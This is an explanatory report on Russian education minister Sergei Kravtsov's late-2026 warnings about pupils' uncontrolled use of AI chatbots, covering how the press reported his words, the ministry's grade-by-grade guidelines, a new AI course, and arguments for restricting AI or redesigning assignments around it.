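# Russian education minister Sergei Kravtsov on AI as a key challenge for schools

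## What Kravtsov said, and the schools he was speaking about

On 26 November 2026 Sergei Kravtsov, the Russian minister responsible for schools, warned that artificial intelligence lowers the quality of education when pupils use it without control, but said it raises quality when it supplements a teacher's work. He was evidently thinking mainly of chatbots, which are programs built on large language models that answer questions and write text on request. Russian officials and newspapers often call them "neural networks".

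RIA Novosti's *Kravtsov Assesses the Threats and Possibilities of AI in Education* (2026) contains the longest version of the warning. Kravtsov said that if pupils use AI "without control, chaotically", quality falls and the education system undergoes "degradation", because children copy with the help of AI instead of doing their homework and tests themselves. He also said that quality rises where the use of AI is "pedagogically justified" and adds to the traditional system and the teacher's work.

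Rutkovskaya (2026), in *Kravtsov: AI's Tasks Include Helping Pupils with Learning Difficulties* for the news service Vesti, gives more detail on how Kravtsov expects AI to improve education. He said AI could give a pupil who finds a topic hard different tasks at different levels and show the material in another form, perhaps an interactive one. Quality and motivation will rise, he said, if AI is an assistant, lets children master topics without skipping any, builds basic knowledge and does not halt the development of their thinking. These conditions already contain much of the conclusion, since an AI that builds basic knowledge and leaves thinking unharmed has improved education more or less by definition. The claim that can still be tested is that extra tasks at the right level and other ways of presenting a topic would produce these gains.

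### Headlines and quotations

Kravtsov said that uncontrolled use of AI "leads" to the degradation of education, but RIA Novosti's headline has "will lead" and the first line of its report has "may lead". The Vesti report, Rutkovskaya (2026), *Kravtsov: Uncontrolled Use of AI May Lead to the Degradation of Education*, also has "may lead" in its headline and "leads" in the quotation below. Its quotation includes two phrases missing from RIA Novosti's version. Kravtsov introduces the claim with "we see", and he softens "degradation" by describing a fall in quality, "one could say, degradation". Two days later, Priemskaya (2026), *Intelligence as Art*, in the newspaper Izvestia, gave a milder paraphrase, that uncontrolled use may harm pupils' academic performance.

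The wording affects how the minister's claim can be checked. "Will lead" is a forecast that can't be tested yet. "May lead" is very hard to refute, because a single bad school would confirm it. "Leads", together with "we see", describes Russian schools now and needs evidence that already exists. Since Kravtsov himself used the present tense, it seems fair to judge his claim on that basis. "Degradation of the education system" is also a broader charge than lower marks. If enough pupils copy, teachers can no longer tell from marks who has understood what, and the system can get worse in that way even before anyone has measured a loss of knowledge.

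A second headline changed the sense more. Vesti announced that Kravtsov had called AI the key challenge in education. *Kravtsov Calls AI the Key Challenge in Education* (Rutkovskaya, 2026) gives the full quotation, in which he says the key challenge is "probably" a task, which is to have AI help the education system and solve the problems it can, in particular work with children who have difficulty learning. The headline writer dropped "probably" and applied "key challenge" to the technology instead of the task. The Russian word *vyzov*, like the English "challenge", can mean a threat or a demanding job, so the change is easy to miss. The headline has some basis, because elsewhere in the interview Kravtsov does call AI a challenge because of the effects of uncontrolled use. But he used "key" for the task of making AI useful. Someone who saw only the headline could think he opposes AI in schools,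 but he wants schools to use it, on conditions.

According to RIA Novosti, Kravtsov was speaking to journalists; according to Rutkovskaya, he was giving Vesti an interview. Neither outlet names an event or a place. He probably spoke once, to several reporters, and each newsroom described the occasion differently. The sentence about justified use is almost word for word the same in both reports, and the "on the other hand" that should follow Vesti's "on the one hand" appears in RIA Novosti's text.

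The Russian state owns both outlets, Vesti through the broadcaster VGTRK and RIA Novosti through the media group Rossiya Segodnya. Their reports of 26 November are good evidence of what Kravtsov said, but they contain no follow-up questions, figures or outside opinions that would help readers judge whether he is right.

### From September to November

Kravtsov's tone had sharpened over the autumn. On 1 September, the first day of the school year, he told Vesti that copying homework with AI is "not always right" (Mamrov, 2026, *Russian Pupils Will Hear about the Risks of AI*). His reason, more specific than anything he said in November, was that homework repeats and consolidates what the class covered, so a pupil who copies misses the repetition.

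On 2 October, at a session of the All-Russian Expert Pedagogical Council during a forum for class teachers, Kravtsov answered a question about the future of AI by saying that the main pedagogical challenge is to preserve children's independent thinking. According to Lenta.ru's *Education Ministry Describes the Main Pedagogical Challenge* (2026), he also advised assessing a pupil's reasoning and own conclusions instead of the finished answer. Tatar-inform's *Kravtsov Names the Main Pedagogical Challenge in Introducing AI in Schools* (2026) includes the ability to check information and argue for a conclusion in the reasoning to be assessed. He repeated this concern on 26 November, when one of his conditions was that AI must not stop pupils' thinking from developing.

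Three days after the council, President Vladimir Putin backed the idea of an AI system for education and warned that thoughtless use would harm pupils' results. Kravtsov promised Putin that the ministry would not allow a "simplification" of education, according to Kazakov (2026) in *Education Ministry Will Create a Neural Network for Education*. Vesti filed an item on Putin's warning under the word "degradation", which Kravtsov used seven weeks later. He may have picked it up there, though the word is common in Russian arguments about schools. By 11 November he was telling journalists that uncontrolled use can worsen children's knowledge, according to Belkin (2026) in *Sovereign Neural Network for Schools Planned for This School Year*.

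On 20 November Kravtsov gave Vesti a long interview, which it published as several items. In one of them, *Kravtsov Calls Artificial Intelligence a Big Challenge for Education* (Verpeta, 2026), he called AI "a big challenge" for the education system and said that practically all pupils use it to some degree. He described an open lesson he had taught with Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that makes its own chatbot. They asked pupils from grades 5–7 whether they used AI. Nearly all said yes, and they mostly used an American model. One lesson in which children answered a minister in public is a poor basis for estimating AI use across the country. Kravtsov also said that many pupils take ready-made answers and in effect do no homework, that foreign models leak children's personal data, and that quality is falling in countries that do not regulate AI. The same day, Vedomosti's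 *Kravtsov Opposes Abolishing Homework in Schools* (2026) reported his view that abolishing homework, or letting AI do it, can harm the quality of education.

On 20 November, Vesti's headline had Kravtsov saying that AI will not be able to replace teachers, but the text of the article, *Kravtsov Says Artificial Intelligence Cannot Replace Teachers* (Zakharova, 2026), has no such sentence. It reports his opinion that the aims of schooling will stay the same however far AI advances, and that the teacher's role will only grow. Six days later, Rutkovskaya repeated the headline's version as something the minister had said. He may well believe it, but the Vesti text attributes only the weaker statement to him.

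### The minister and the schools

Kravtsov has been minister since January 2020. Before that he ran Rosobrnadzor, the federal agency that oversees the state exams, so he had to deal with copying long before students had chatbots. His ministry is officially called the Ministry of Enlightenment (Minprosveshcheniya), usually shortened in English to "Ministry of Education". Universities have had a separate ministry since 2018.

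Kravtsov's responsibilities cover preschools through vocational colleges. In February 2026 he declared a Year of Preschool Education, according to *At the All-Russian Forum "Teacher – The Future of Russia!"* (2026) from MGPPU, a Moscow university of psychology and education. MGPPU's *Sergey Kravtsov* (2026) reports that he met Putin in March to discuss general schooling and secondary vocational education.

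Within that field the ministry has strong means of deciding what schools teach. Kravtsov listed them to Vesti on 20 November as common curricula, state textbooks, and shared approaches to teacher training and moral upbringing. He said that if every school uses its own programme and textbook, the result is "to a certain degree chaos" and quality drops (Karpenko, 2026, *Kravtsov Announces the Creation of a Sovereign Education System in Russia*). He was not talking about AI, but six days later he gave the same diagnosis for it, saying that "chaotic" use causes quality to fall. This suggests that central rules are his habitual answer to problems of quality. The ministry has already issued guidelines on AI and introduced a course on it for grades 5–11. But its reach is limited, because regional and municipal authorities run most schools, and neither they nor the ministry can control what pupils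 do on their phones at home.

Russian children usually spend eleven years at school, in three stages.

| Stage | Grades | Usual ages | State exam at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1–4 | about 7 to 10 | none |
| Basic | 5–9 | about 11 to 15 | OGE (Main State Exam) |
| Upper secondary | 10–11 | about 16 to 17 | EGE (Unified State Exam) |

After the OGE, many pupils leave for vocational colleges, while the others go on to grade 10. Alekseeva (2026) reported in *"Additional Exams in Grade 11 May Be Excessive"* that Kravtsov told the state channel RT on 27 November that every child's right to enter grade 10 is "absolute". The EGE is both a school-leaving exam and the main route into university. Pupils sit the OGE and the EGE under supervision and without their phones. A child who has copied from a chatbot all year may have excellent homework marks and a poor exam result, so exam results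 are one of the better places to look for the damage that Kravtsov describes. The pupils at the lesson with Gref, roughly 11 to 13 years old, are at least two years from their first state exam.

### Terms

*Struggling pupils* are those who find a topic or a whole subject hard to master, with or without a diagnosed disability. Kravtsov spoke of both children who have difficulties in learning and children who are slow to grasp "this or that topic". The second description fits almost every pupil at some point, so his hope for AI applies to far more children than special education does.

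*Unsupervised use* means using AI for schoolwork in a way that no teacher has set, permitted or checked. Kravtsov's words, "uncontrolled" and "chaotic", are less specific. On 20 November he was speaking of countries that do not regulate AI, so he meant a lack of government control. On 26 November he seems to have meant a lack of control by teachers. Evidence about one kind of control does not necessarily apply to the other.

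Pupils who use AI may already differ from those who do not, so comparing the two groups is not enough to show whether AI changes how much pupils learn. Weak pupils may turn to a chatbot because they are behind, which would make it look harmful, while keen pupils may try every new tool, which would make it look helpful. A *randomised trial* avoids this problem by deciding at random who uses the chatbot. For example, a draw might assign twenty of forty classes to work with a chatbot while the other twenty work as before. With enough classes, the two groups will be much alike at the start, so researchers can attribute a clear difference on a later test to the chatbot.

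Different trials use different tests, so researchers convert the gap between the groups into an *effect size*. They subtract the comparison group's average from the chatbot group's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the chatbot classes average 60 points, the other classes average 56, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is (60 − 56) / 20 = 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the middle pupil in the chatbot group would then outscore about 58 per cent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 per cent expected with no effect. A negative effect size means that the chatbot group did worse.

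### The claims that evidence can test

Kravtsov's remarks of 20 and 26 November contain the following claims. He states all of them outright except the fifth and the second half of the sixth, but his position depends on those too.

1. Practically all Russian pupils use AI to some degree, and many copy their homework and tests from it. Surveys of pupils can test this, if the pupils answer honestly.
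2. Unsupervised use makes pupils learn less. The best evidence would be trials that end with a test taken without AI.
3. AI that supplements a teacher's work raises the quality of education. This needs a comparison with the same teaching without AI, and not with unsupervised use, which is an easier rival to beat.
4. AI helps struggling pupils in particular, through tasks at different levels and material in other forms. A trial would have to report results for weaker pupils separately, because an average gain can come entirely from the strong ones.
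5. Schools can control how pupils use AI. If they cannot, the difference between controlled and chaotic use exists on paper only.
6. Foreign models put pupils' personal data at risk, and a model built for the Russian state would be safer.
7. The quality of education is falling in countries that do not regulate AI, and the lack of regulation is the reason.

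## The ministry's position: AI under a teacher's control

The Ministry of Education wants pupils to use AI for schoolwork only when a teacher has agreed to it, with older pupils given more freedom to use it than younger ones. The best case for this is that pupils already use chatbots, whether or not adults approve. A school that banned chatbots would have no say over their use at home and would lose its chance to show pupils a better use than copying.

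The other argument for a teacher's control is that the same chatbot can replace a pupil's thinking or support it. A pupil who asks for a finished essay skips the thinking the essay was meant to exercise, while one who is stuck on a concept can ask for a second explanation and then go on thinking. A rule about which programs are allowed cannot separate these uses, because whether AI helps depends on what the task is for. Letting software do the arithmetic would ruin a lesson on long division but do no harm in a grade 11 project on rainfall, and the teacher who set the work is best placed to tell the difference.

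A weakness in the argument is that if a ban on AI cannot be enforced at home, neither can a teacher's refusal to permit it. A defender can reply that teachers still influence homework by choosing tasks that are hard to hand over to AI and by asking pupils the next day to explain what they wrote. The whole position therefore depends on how well schools can control pupils' use of AI in practice, which the argument does not settle.

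### The September guidelines

The ministry turned this position into methodological recommendations for teachers. RIA Novosti had seen the document by 12 September, according to Ilyukhin (2026), *From Which Grade Pupils Will Be Allowed to Use AI*, in Vesti. Three days later, *AI in School* (2026) reported in the teachers' newspaper Uchitelskaya Gazeta that the ministry had sent the document to the regions. The ministry's press office publicised it on 26 September. *Critical Thinking, Safety, Responsibility*, a detailed summary by Agranovich (2026) in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported Kravtsov's comment that AI was already becoming part of the educational environment and that teachers needed reference points for using it.

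The table combines Agranovich's summary with the press office's wording in RIA Novosti's *Education Ministry Explains How Pupils Can Use AI* (2026).

| Grades | What pupils may do with AI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Nothing on their own, only work with the teacher's help | The teacher |
| 5–9 | Search for information and sort it roughly, get further explanations of difficult concepts, visualise material, build quick models, test hypotheses | The teacher, by giving permission |
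| 10–11 | All of the above, and project and research work: analysing large data sets, building forecasting models, automating calculations, making visuals to present results | The teacher, by giving permission |
| All | Nothing in exams, or in tasks where pupils must personally show what they have learned | The guidelines rule it out |

The first dividing line is at the end of primary school. This is convenient for schools, because a grade 5 class usually has a different teacher for each subject, but it probably reflects how schools are organised more than any finding about ten-year-olds.

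Teachers may also restrict AI in tasks that develop analysis, argument and creative thinking, if it could interfere with the task's purpose. Pupils already need permission to use AI, so teachers hardly need a separate right to restrict it. The clause makes more sense if the ministry expects teachers to give permission broadly, say for a whole subject or term, and then make exceptions. In that case, pupils in many classrooms would be able to use AI more freely by default than the table suggests.

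Most of the uses the ministry permits are for teachers. Agranovich lists lesson notes, tests, presentations, diagrams, videos, school reports and electronic registers. Teachers may also use AI to rehearse conflicts and get advice on resolving them. In class they can ask pupils to find the mistake in a chatbot's answer, which is perhaps the neatest idea in the guidelines, since pupils need to know the topic to do it. The guidelines also suggest uses for each school subject. In literature, a class can generate portraits of a book's characters or have AI read passages aloud as a model for expressive reading, according to Tretyak (2026) in *AI in School: What Pupils May Do and What Only the Teacher May*, for the site Regions.ru.

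The recommendations already reflect Kravtsov's November hope of helping struggling pupils, but the teacher is the user, so pupils need not use a chatbot themselves. Teachers may use AI to adapt materials to different levels, including for children with disabilities, and to analyse results to spot difficulties. Govorit Moskva's *Education Ministry Sends Schools Recommendations on Using AI* (2026) specifies that difficulties should be detected early.

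The ministry's own data rules make that plan harder to carry out. Teachers must not upload personal data, marks or character references to AI services, and Govorit Moskva also lists children's work as forbidden. But a program needs a boy's marks or exercises to detect that he has stopped understanding fractions in grade 6. Govorit Moskva reports that teachers must anonymise whatever they send to outside servers. Agranovich reports that they may upload identifying data only with the parents' separate consent, after a warning about the risks. Anonymising data and getting consent both take work, and more of it the more children a teacher wants to help. The ministry also tells schools to prefer services built on Russian models and state educational systems, which its planned state school model would help them do.

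In exchange for these freedoms, teachers must check every piece of AI material for factual accuracy, suitability to the pupils' age and agreement with the federal standards and curricula. Olga Khlytina, who heads an institute at the teacher-training university NGPU, adds in Tretyak's article that the material must fit Russia's "spiritual and moral values". Teachers must not pass off AI text as their own. They should mark it "Created with the help of AI", tell parents that they use AI, and explain the rules and risks to pupils.

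Agranovich reports that the teacher always makes the final decision and is responsible for the consequences. The weakness of this arrangement is that teachers must answer for it if they permit AI and something goes wrong, but risk nothing under the guidelines if they never permit it. Cautious teachers may therefore refuse routinely, leaving their pupils with something close to the ban that the ministry's argument was supposed to avoid.

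### Recommendations reported as bans

Several outlets described the document as a set of prohibitions. Prikhodko (2026), in *Education Ministry Sets the Rules for Pupils' Use of AI*, for the news site Life.ru, wrote that Russian pupils "have been forbidden" to use AI in assessments and, in grades 1–4, to work with it alone. Tretyak left out "alone" and wrote that primary pupils may not use AI services. That version would prevent a grade 3 teacher from putting a chatbot on the classroom screen, which Agranovich's version would allow.

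Other reports worded the same rules more softly. Ilyukhin began by saying that independent use of AI is "not recommended" in grades 1–4. RIA Novosti's *Education Ministry Urges Teachers Not to Upload Pupils' Data to AI Services* (2026) uses "not recommended" for a rule that Agranovich gives as "must not".

The document as a whole is advisory. Uchitelskaya Gazeta describes it as methodological recommendations for teaching staff on using AI in their professional work. When a Russian ministry wants to bind schools, it issues an order and has the Ministry of Justice register it. Methodological recommendations are advice, and a school that departs from them does not break the law merely by doing so. But the journalists who wrote "forbidden" had some basis for it. Even Ilyukhin, who opens cautiously, reports that AI use "is not permitted" in assessments, so the ministry seems to have included some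 flat prohibitions in an advisory document.

Other rules already make some of those prohibitions binding. State exam rules ban phones from the exam room, and the law on personal data restricts what a school may do with information about a child. Schools can make the rest binding on their own pupils through their internal rules. Where a school has not done this, a grade 8 pupil who uses a chatbot without permission has only disobeyed a teacher.

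### Two pupils and their work

Suppose a grade 7 pupil has to write an essay on whether Taras Bulba, the Cossack in Gogol's story, was right to kill his son. The pupil should not use AI until the literature teacher gives permission. If the teacher agrees, the pupil may use a chatbot for searches and explanations, such as who the Cossacks were, why they were fighting the Poles or what an old word means. The pupil might also ask which scenes count against their own view. That could pass as testing a hypothesis, but it comes close to having the chatbot build the argument, and the teacher may rule it out because an essay like this trains pupils to argue. If the essay is a test of what the pupil can do alone, the pupil may not use AI at all.

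Agranovich and Prikhodko both report that pupils may not hand in work that AI has created *completely*. This wording does not cover an essay with two paragraphs from a chatbot and three by the pupil, so the teacher has to judge it. Prikhodko reports that the ministry does not treat AI detectors as conclusive, because they make mistakes, and leaves the decision to the teacher when copying is suspected.

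A grade 10 pupil might use thirty years of daily temperatures for a project on whether winters in her town are getting milder. With her teacher's agreement, she may use AI to clean the data, calculate averages, fit a forecasting model and draw the charts for her presentation. A grade 7 pupil would not be allowed to use AI for much of this, although both may use it for quick modelling. According to another Vesti report, *Pupils Can Use AI for a Number of Study Tasks* (Mamonova, 2026), the ministry expects older pupils to learn to write clear queries, judge the results, check facts and rework what AI has produced. If AI calculates that winters have warmed by two degrees, for example, she should be able to confirm that figure from her own table.

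If she had surveyed her neighbours about their heating bills, she would have to keep confidential answers out of the chatbot. She also may not submit a wholly generated project as her own. The rules are harder to apply when the school marks the project, because the guidelines allow AI in project work but exclude it from tasks in which pupils personally demonstrate what they have learned, and a marked project is both. One sensible solution would be to let her use AI while preparing and have her answer questions about the work without it. Her teacher again decides, and a teacher at another school could decide differently.

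### Homework stays

The grade 7 pupil would probably write that essay at home, where the teacher's control is weakest. One response would be to give up homework, but Vedomosti reported that Kravtsov opposes this. Demyanova's (2026) Life.ru article, *AI instead of Lessons*, mentions his opposition in the headline, but the text quotes him only on the copying, which he calls "a big risk". She also reports that he wants rules for using AI and wants pupils to hear about its possible consequences as well as its advantages. His opposition to giving up homework is a stated position and does not change existing practice.

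Kravtsov argued in September that homework consolidates what the class has covered, which holds for pupils who do the work but not for those who copy. Still, abolishing homework would take practice away from the honest pupils without giving any to the others, so copying alone does not justify abolishing it. Copying is a stronger argument against marking homework in the old way. Kravtsov's October advice to assess reasoning supports a change in marking, and Tretyak notes that teachers may restrict AI in homework as well as in lessons. A teacher could keep setting problems for the evening and give the mark for a two-minute explanation at the board.

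### The new course

The ministry also wants to teach pupils about AI. On 21 August it announced a course called "Artificial Intelligence and Information Security" for all schools, according to Life.ru's *A Course on AI and Information Security Will Appear in Russian Schools* (2026). A teacher proposed the course and Kravtsov backed it, as Vechernyaya Kazan's *Schools Will Get an AI and Information Security Course* (2026) reported. It is for grades 5–11, starting at the age when pupils may first use AI themselves.

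Reports disagree on whether the course is compulsory. Monakhova's *A Compulsory Course on AI and Digital Security Will Appear in Russian Schools* (2026), published on the business site RB.ru, cites Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development. INFOX.ru's *Schools Will Get an Extracurricular AI Course for Grades 5–11* (2026) is inconsistent. According to a photo caption, Kravtsov said the subject will be compulsory from the next school year, but the page's description says the ministry has not called it compulsory.

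The evidence suggests that the classes are extracurricular. The ministry used that word in August, and so did Karymova (2026) in *Education Ministry Sets the Hours of Extracurricular AI Classes*, a Vesti report based on a ministry document that the news agency TASS had seen. Classes in the Samara region began as extracurricular work in late November, according to Samara Today's *Classes on AI and Information Security Begin in Samara Region's Schools* (2026). Shadaev does not run schools, and a photo caption is weak evidence that the classes' status has changed.

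The word "extracurricular" can mislead in English, however, because it suggests an optional club. Karymova reports that this course will be in the school timetable, and the ministry wants every school to teach it. Russian schools have had a similar class since 2022, the Monday "Conversations about Important Things", which is officially extracurricular, although many schools expect every student to attend. Schools therefore have to offer the new course, but it is not a regular subject like algebra.

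Reports also differ on the start date. The August announcement gave the second quarter of the 2026/27 school year, which begins in November, and the Samara classes fit that date. Karymova gives 2027. Samara Today says the region has joined a federal project, so regions may be starting at different times, with all schools due to follow by September 2027. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the reports, including the caption about the next school year.

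The course will take half an hour a week in grades 5 and 6 and an hour a week in grades 7–11, or 17 and 34 hours over a full 34-week school year. Karymova says it covers information security, online fraud and the dangers of the modern information environment. Maksim Kostenko, a ministry expert who heads an institute for curriculum research, mentioned recognising deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people) and protecting personal data, according to Krachun (2026) in *What the Course on AI and Information Security Will Teach*. The course also includes some AI. Valentin Klimov of the nuclear university MEPhI told Vesti that children get practical examples of how neural networks answer questions and generate data, as Kazakov (2026) reported in *Expert Assesses the New Course on AI and Cybersecurity in Schools*. In Samara pupils learn the basics of AI, how to check its answers and how to take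 responsibility for their own decisions.

Much of this is useful, but a good part of it protects children from fraudsters, forgers and data thieves. Kravtsov complains that pupils harm their own education by copying, which a lesson on deepfakes doesn't address. Teaching pupils to check a chatbot's answers comes closest, because a pupil who has found a mistake has a reason not to copy blindly. The course also needs teachers who can teach it. Samara Today reports that more than 5,000 teachers in the region have had training, but doesn't say how long it lasted or what they can do afterwards.

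Informatics, the school subject that covers computing, also deals with AI. Vechernyaya Kazan reported that pupils would study AI in more depth this school year, and that the advanced level would include data analysis. Informatics is an ordinary graded subject, compulsory from grade 7, so pupils are more likely to study AI and be tested on it there. It would also help the grade 10 pupil with the temperature records understand what her forecasting model does.

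### Putin's support

President Putin has backed this position in general terms. On 5 October he told prize-winning teachers that AI must not lead to degradation or make intellectual abilities seem worthless. He said the danger comes when a pupil merely presses "a little button" for the right answer and does not train "his own neural networks", meaning the brain. Rutkovskaya (2026), *Putin Urges Schools Not to Let Education Degrade as AI Develops*, reports these remarks and his claim that pupils who do not use AI had done better in olympiads. His warning matches the ministry's distinction between replacing thought and supporting it.

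On 26 November, the day of Kravtsov's warning, Putin spoke at AI Journey, an international AI conference. He said that working with machines must not cause "intellectual fading" and should bring out each person's talent, according to Rutkovskaya (2026), *Putin: Interaction with AI Must Not Lead to the Fading of Intellect*. He said the task was to develop a "didactics of the 21st century" for Russian schools. Didactics is the theory of what to teach, why and how. Moskva 24's *Putin Orders a "Didactics of the 21st Century" for Russian Schools* (2026) describes the task as an order and also reports his proposal to reward teachers whose pupils succeed in AI. The sentence that Vesti quotes names no official or deadline, so it is closer to a goal than an instruction.

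Putin's support makes the ministry's plans more likely to get money and attention, but it isn't evidence that they will work. It may also push the ministry to go further than Kravtsov has. The September guidelines regulate the use of AI within the existing curriculum, and Kravtsov expects the aims of schooling to stay the same. Putin, however, said that Russia must find new answers to the questions of what to teach, why and how. If he is serious about "what" and "why", a teacher's permission to use a chatbot addresses only a small part of what he called for.

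## Two rival positions: less AI for children, or lessons rebuilt around it

Some Russians think children should use AI less than the ministry's guidelines allow. Others think the guidelines keep too much of traditional teaching, and that teachers should change their lessons and set different assignments now that a chatbot can do so many of the current ones. Almost everyone on both sides believes that a pupil who lets AI do the thinking learns little.

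### The case for less AI

On 5 October, Alexander Losev called on all parents to limit their children's access to AI tools, according to Mironov (2026), *Expert Losev Describes the Danger of Pupils' Excessive Use of AI*, in Vesti. Losev sits on the presidium of the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, a Russian foreign-policy association. He considers a decline in children's cognitive abilities very dangerous, because children have to learn to think. He said knowledge must come with difficulty, "through tears", through thinking problems over and perhaps with strain on the parents' nerves. He complained that in early September a well-known browser had offered him an AI agent to do homework.

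The argument is strong when a pupil can work through the difficulty herself. If she works out why two negatives make a positive, she will probably remember it better than if she reads the answer. But a pupil who missed that lesson and can't begin the exercise may end up in tears without learning anything. Psychologists call obstacles that improve learning "desirable difficulties", but many obstacles in homework don't improve learning. A chatbot's hint could remove the useless obstacles and leave the useful ones, so Losev has a better case against chatbots giving finished answers than against children having access to them. His own example fits this narrower case, because he objected to a company that advertised homework done by software, though he asked parents rather than the company to act.

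Natalia Kopytova, who runs a school called Skolka, shares the diagnosis. "If AI 'thinks' for the child, the child does not learn," she told RT on 24 November, as reported in Alekseeva's *If AI "Thinks" for the Child, the Pupil Does Not Learn* (2026). She cited a trial in which pupils did worse once they lost access to a chatbot, unless it had worked as a tutor. But she opposes a ban, objecting instead to "excessive" use. She thinks schools should let AI suggest options while the pupil judges and chooses between them, and her rule is that pupils attempt the work themselves before turning to AI. She is arguably stricter than the ministry here, since the published summaries of its guidelines set no such order, so a grade 7 pupil with permission could consult a chatbot before writing anything.

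The most powerful official to give a similar warning was Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration. On 15 September he told a youth festival in Yekaterinburg that children and students who use AI as a substitute "very quickly" lose ground in their education, according to RT's *Oreshkin Notes the Risk of a Loss of Education among Children Who Often Use AI* (2026). The headline uses the word "often", but Oreshkin was talking about how children use AI, not how frequently. His warning would cover a student who has a chatbot write one essay a month, but not one who asks it ten questions a day about a physics problem she is solving.

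Oreshkin's reported remarks go no further than the ministry's line on policy. They include no ban or limit, and they draw the same distinction between replacing thought and supporting it. He does go further than the ministry on how quickly the harm comes. He said he was describing recent international research, and added that people who fully trust an AI's answer think less critically. That claim resembles a finding from a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, which Digital Economy's *Scenarios of AI's Influence on Education* (2026) summarises. The researchers questioned 319 knowledge workers about their own use of AI. If Oreshkin had that survey in mind, it is weak support for a claim about how quickly children fall behind.

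Other critics also hold positions close to the ministry's. RT reports that the Duma deputy Anatoly Wasserman wanted AI to remain an auxiliary tool in school, which is what Kravtsov wants. In RT's *Ready-Made AI Answers May Keep Children from Thinking* (2026), the education specialist Vlad Zavadsky says that such answers can hinder independent thinking if they replace a child's own attempts, so he is objecting to copying rather than to AI in general.

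Natalya Kaspersky, the president of the data-security group InfoWatch, takes a harder line in a comment that Digital Economy printed. She says that education is a conservative function that nobody should change chaotically, and that AI is an unproven technology that often invents facts. She argues that teaching methods must come before the technology. How much this would restrict AI in schools depends on what counts as a method. Schools have already met her condition if the September guidelines are enough, but if she means methods that someone has tested and measured, then by her standard the ministry has permitted a good deal too early.

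The public seems stricter than most of these speakers. *Experts Name the Reason for Parents' Fears about Using AI in Study* (Lvova, 2026, Izvestia) reports a poll by VTsIOM, a state-owned polling centre, in which about 46 per cent of Russians were not ready to let children use AI for school assignments and another 30 per cent would allow it only in some subjects. These percentages are for Russians in general, not just parents. At most about a quarter would allow it in every subject, as the ministry does from grade 5 if the teacher agrees.

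Digital Economy cites another VTsIOM finding, in which also 46 per cent expect AI to worsen the knowledge pupils acquire, while 24 per cent expect it to help them master new material. The most common fear, named by 36 per cent, was that less mental effort would lead to intellectual degradation, so Kravtsov's warning of "degradation" was likely to find a receptive audience.

### Limits on something children already use

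Any limit has to deal with AI use that is already widespread. Kravtsov believes that practically all pupils use AI. According to Digital Economy, the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, found that 87 per cent of students use it in their studies. In Russian, the word *student* normally means someone at university or college, so the figure is a poor guide to use among ten-year-olds. A child whose parents forbid chatbots can borrow a friend's phone, and may learn mainly to hide the habit. Limits at home also depend on parents having time in the evening to enforce them, and the children whose parents lack that time may include many who are already behind.

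The restrictive side can answer that many pupils use AI only occasionally, even if its use is widespread. In the same survey, only 10.7 per cent used AI daily and 36 per cent more than once a week, so more than half used it less often or not at all. Parents could reduce use without ending it. The fact that many pupils copy also does not make copying harmless. Russian pupils copied worked homework answers from books and websites long before chatbots, and schools continued to treat this as cheating.

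This answer works best for the youngest children, whose parents often control any phone they have. It is much weaker for a fifteen-year-old. The case for restriction is therefore strongest in grades 1–4, where the ministry already rules out independent use of AI for schoolwork. Losev would add a limit in the evening and at weekends, when no teacher is there.

### If a chatbot can do it, change the assignment

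Supporters of redesign see the same habit as a reason to change assignments. If a chatbot can summarise a chapter in ten seconds, a good summary no longer shows that the pupil has read the chapter. The teacher can try to stop pupils from using the chatbot, or can set work that is still useful when they do. In a 25 August headline, Vesti attributed to an analyst named Reznikov the view that school assignments need adapting to AI.

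"Adapting" covers changes of very different sizes. In October, Kravtsov advised keeping the essay and marking the reasoning behind it. Kopytova would also change the tasks. She wants more that begin with the word "make", such as running an experiment, building a model or solving a real problem, because a child who has grown a plant knows what came of it and why. Digital Economy recommends that education systems teach pupils to work with AI assistants instead of memorising facts, which would change the aims of schooling, while Kravtsov expects those aims to stay the same.

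Digital Economy gives the fullest argument for redesign. It calls stopping the spread of AI in education "impossible and inexpedient", and cites Socrates' criticism of writing and past fears that calculators would ruin arithmetic. The calculator example only partly supports this argument, because schools accepted calculators partly by restricting them. Russia's state exam in mathematics still excludes them, while the physics exam allows simple ones. Also, even if a country cannot stop the spread of AI, it may still be possible to keep it away from an eight-year-old who is learning to read.

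The organisation's main practical proposal is for teachers to mark how a pupil reached an answer, judging whether the pupil asked the AI a precise question, checked its response and added their own ideas. In the *Taras Bulba* essay, for instance, a pupil might take the chatbot's list of arguments for the father, cross out the ones the story contradicts, explain each deletion and hand in the result. The teacher would then learn something about the pupil's reading even though the chatbot had written half the page.

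Digital Economy places this change in the most likely of its three scenarios for Russian education. In that scenario, well-run schools use AI to free teachers for mentoring, while weak schools adopt it without a plan and their teaching gets worse. In the optimistic scenario, every pupil works with a patient AI tutor. In the pessimistic one, mass uncontrolled use degrades the whole system, which is nearly what Kravtsov says is happening now. Digital Economy considers that unlikely because it would happen only if teachers and experts did not resist. So the two disagree about how far the damage will spread, though both expect it in some schools.

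The model school in the report is the Skolkovo International Gymnasium, a private school. Its policy lets pupils use AI for searching, brainstorming, explanations, grammar, programming and drafts that they then rework thoroughly. They may not present largely generated work as their own without declaring and reworking it, and AI may produce no more than 30 per cent of a final piece. The staff wrote the policy with the help of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an American model. The limit covers only the amount of generated text, so a pupil could take an essay's whole argument from a chatbot within that 30 per cent and fill the rest with plot summary. The policy mostly regulates AI within ordinary assignments, which makes it closer to the ministry's approach than to rebuilt lessons. Digital Economy lists the effects the school expects but gives no measured results.

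The scientist Yuri Chekhovich shares the hopes of those who would rebuild lessons around AI. His Izvestia column, *A Society of Ready-Made Answers* (2026), is about turning AI into an amplifier of human intelligence and an ally in education, though its title could also suit the restrictive side. The aim of making AI an ally is also compatible with the ministry's supervised assistant, so the redesigners differ from the ministry in how much of the lesson they would change to achieve it.

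Alexander Vaino of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a state-backed development body, wants extensive changes to education. At the St Petersburg economic forum in June he called for a new model, starting with schools, in place of "piecemeal measures", according to the Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *People and Algorithms* (2026). He wants the model to raise labour productivity and ease labour shortages. These are reasonable economic aims, but a grade 5 teacher couldn't work out from them what to do differently, and a school could serve them while neglecting much that Kravtsov wants to preserve.

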